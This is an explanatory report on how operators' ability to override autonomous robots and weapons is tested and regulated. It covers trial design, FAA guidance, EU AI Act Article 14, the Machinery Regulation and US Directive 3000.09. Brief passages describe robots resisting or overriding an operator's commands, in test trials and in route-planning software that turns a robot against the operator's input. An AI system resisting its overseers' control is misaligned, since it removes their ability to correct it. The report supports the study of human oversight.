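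A useful trial would hide the fault in a long stretch of ordinary work and keep the operator busy with her usual tasks. It would count people who never respond as failures, since leaving them out would make the average response time look better. Some trials should also include a robot that is right to resist, because operators who override everything would otherwise score perfectly. Simulators allow faults too dangerous to stage on a real robot, though people may respond differently when they know nobody can get hurt.

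The FAA calls for testing with a representative range of pilots in realistic scenarios, and for manufacturers to document their assumptions about training and skill. Where testers can't measure performance, the circular accepts structured questionnaires, rating scales and interviews, but it recommends using several methods and enough pilots. Pilots' opinions that a warning is clear are still weaker evidence than observing that they notice it unprompted.

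### What European law requires

The EU's general rules on AI and machinery contain no figure comparable to the 50 N limit for overriding a car's lane-keeping assistance.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a button or similar procedure. The article does not define a safe state, which is difficult to determine for a humanoid on a staircase. It also gives no time limit, acceptable failure rate or test of whether oversight is effective.

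These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in gas and electricity supply. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

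The Omnibus also changed the rules for most robots, because they count as machinery. It moved machinery to a section of the Act's Annex I for products whose own laws set the detailed requirements, so Article 14 will not apply directly to a robot that is high-risk only as machinery. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, lawmakers thought applying both sets of rules might create overlaps. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, including Article 14, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Technical standards may eventually set the numbers, but EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that harmonised standards on AI in machinery, which would give manufacturers a recognised way to comply, are not yet available.

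The new requirements may also miss much of the software that operators want to override. The European Union narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI meant solely for purposes such as automation or convenience. A neural network that detects people and triggers the inspection robot's brakes would be a safety component, but the robot's route-planning software might not be, even though it turns the robot round while the operator pushes the stick.

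The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. If a machine needs an emergency stop, the stop must work in every mode, and nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given the command. If there are several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for their stop controls. If a machine's software keeps changing its own behaviour, people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The regulation does not specify what a correction involves or how fast it must take effect. It requires an emergency stop only to act "as quickly as possible" without creating additional risks.

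It also has rules for autonomous mobile machines with a remote supervisor. The supervisor must receive warnings of dangerous situations that need her intervention, and the machine must not operate if the supervisory function is inactive. She may use that function only to stop the machine, start it or send it to a safe position. Steering the inspection robot towards a pipe joint while she is in another building would therefore presumably require a separate remote-control mode.

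### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets policy for the US military's own weapons and does not cover civilian robots. It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must go through realistic testing, and their interfaces must show trained operators the system's status and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

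The directive does not require an override on every autonomous weapon. The operator of a weapon it calls operator-supervised must be able to end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon has failed. The directive does not specify how much damage is unacceptable or how much time the operator should have. A semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that an operator has selected, must not choose new ones if it loses its communications link.

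Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no formal or agreed definition. The US told the United Nations in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. The flexibility allows for weapons as different as a missile defence system and a slow drone, but it gives testers no threshold at which a weapon fails the test.

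The time operators have to intervene may soon matter more. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envision systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor those actions. A person who only monitors has to notice a mistake and stop it before it takes effect. In mid-2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, but no new version seems to have appeared by early October.
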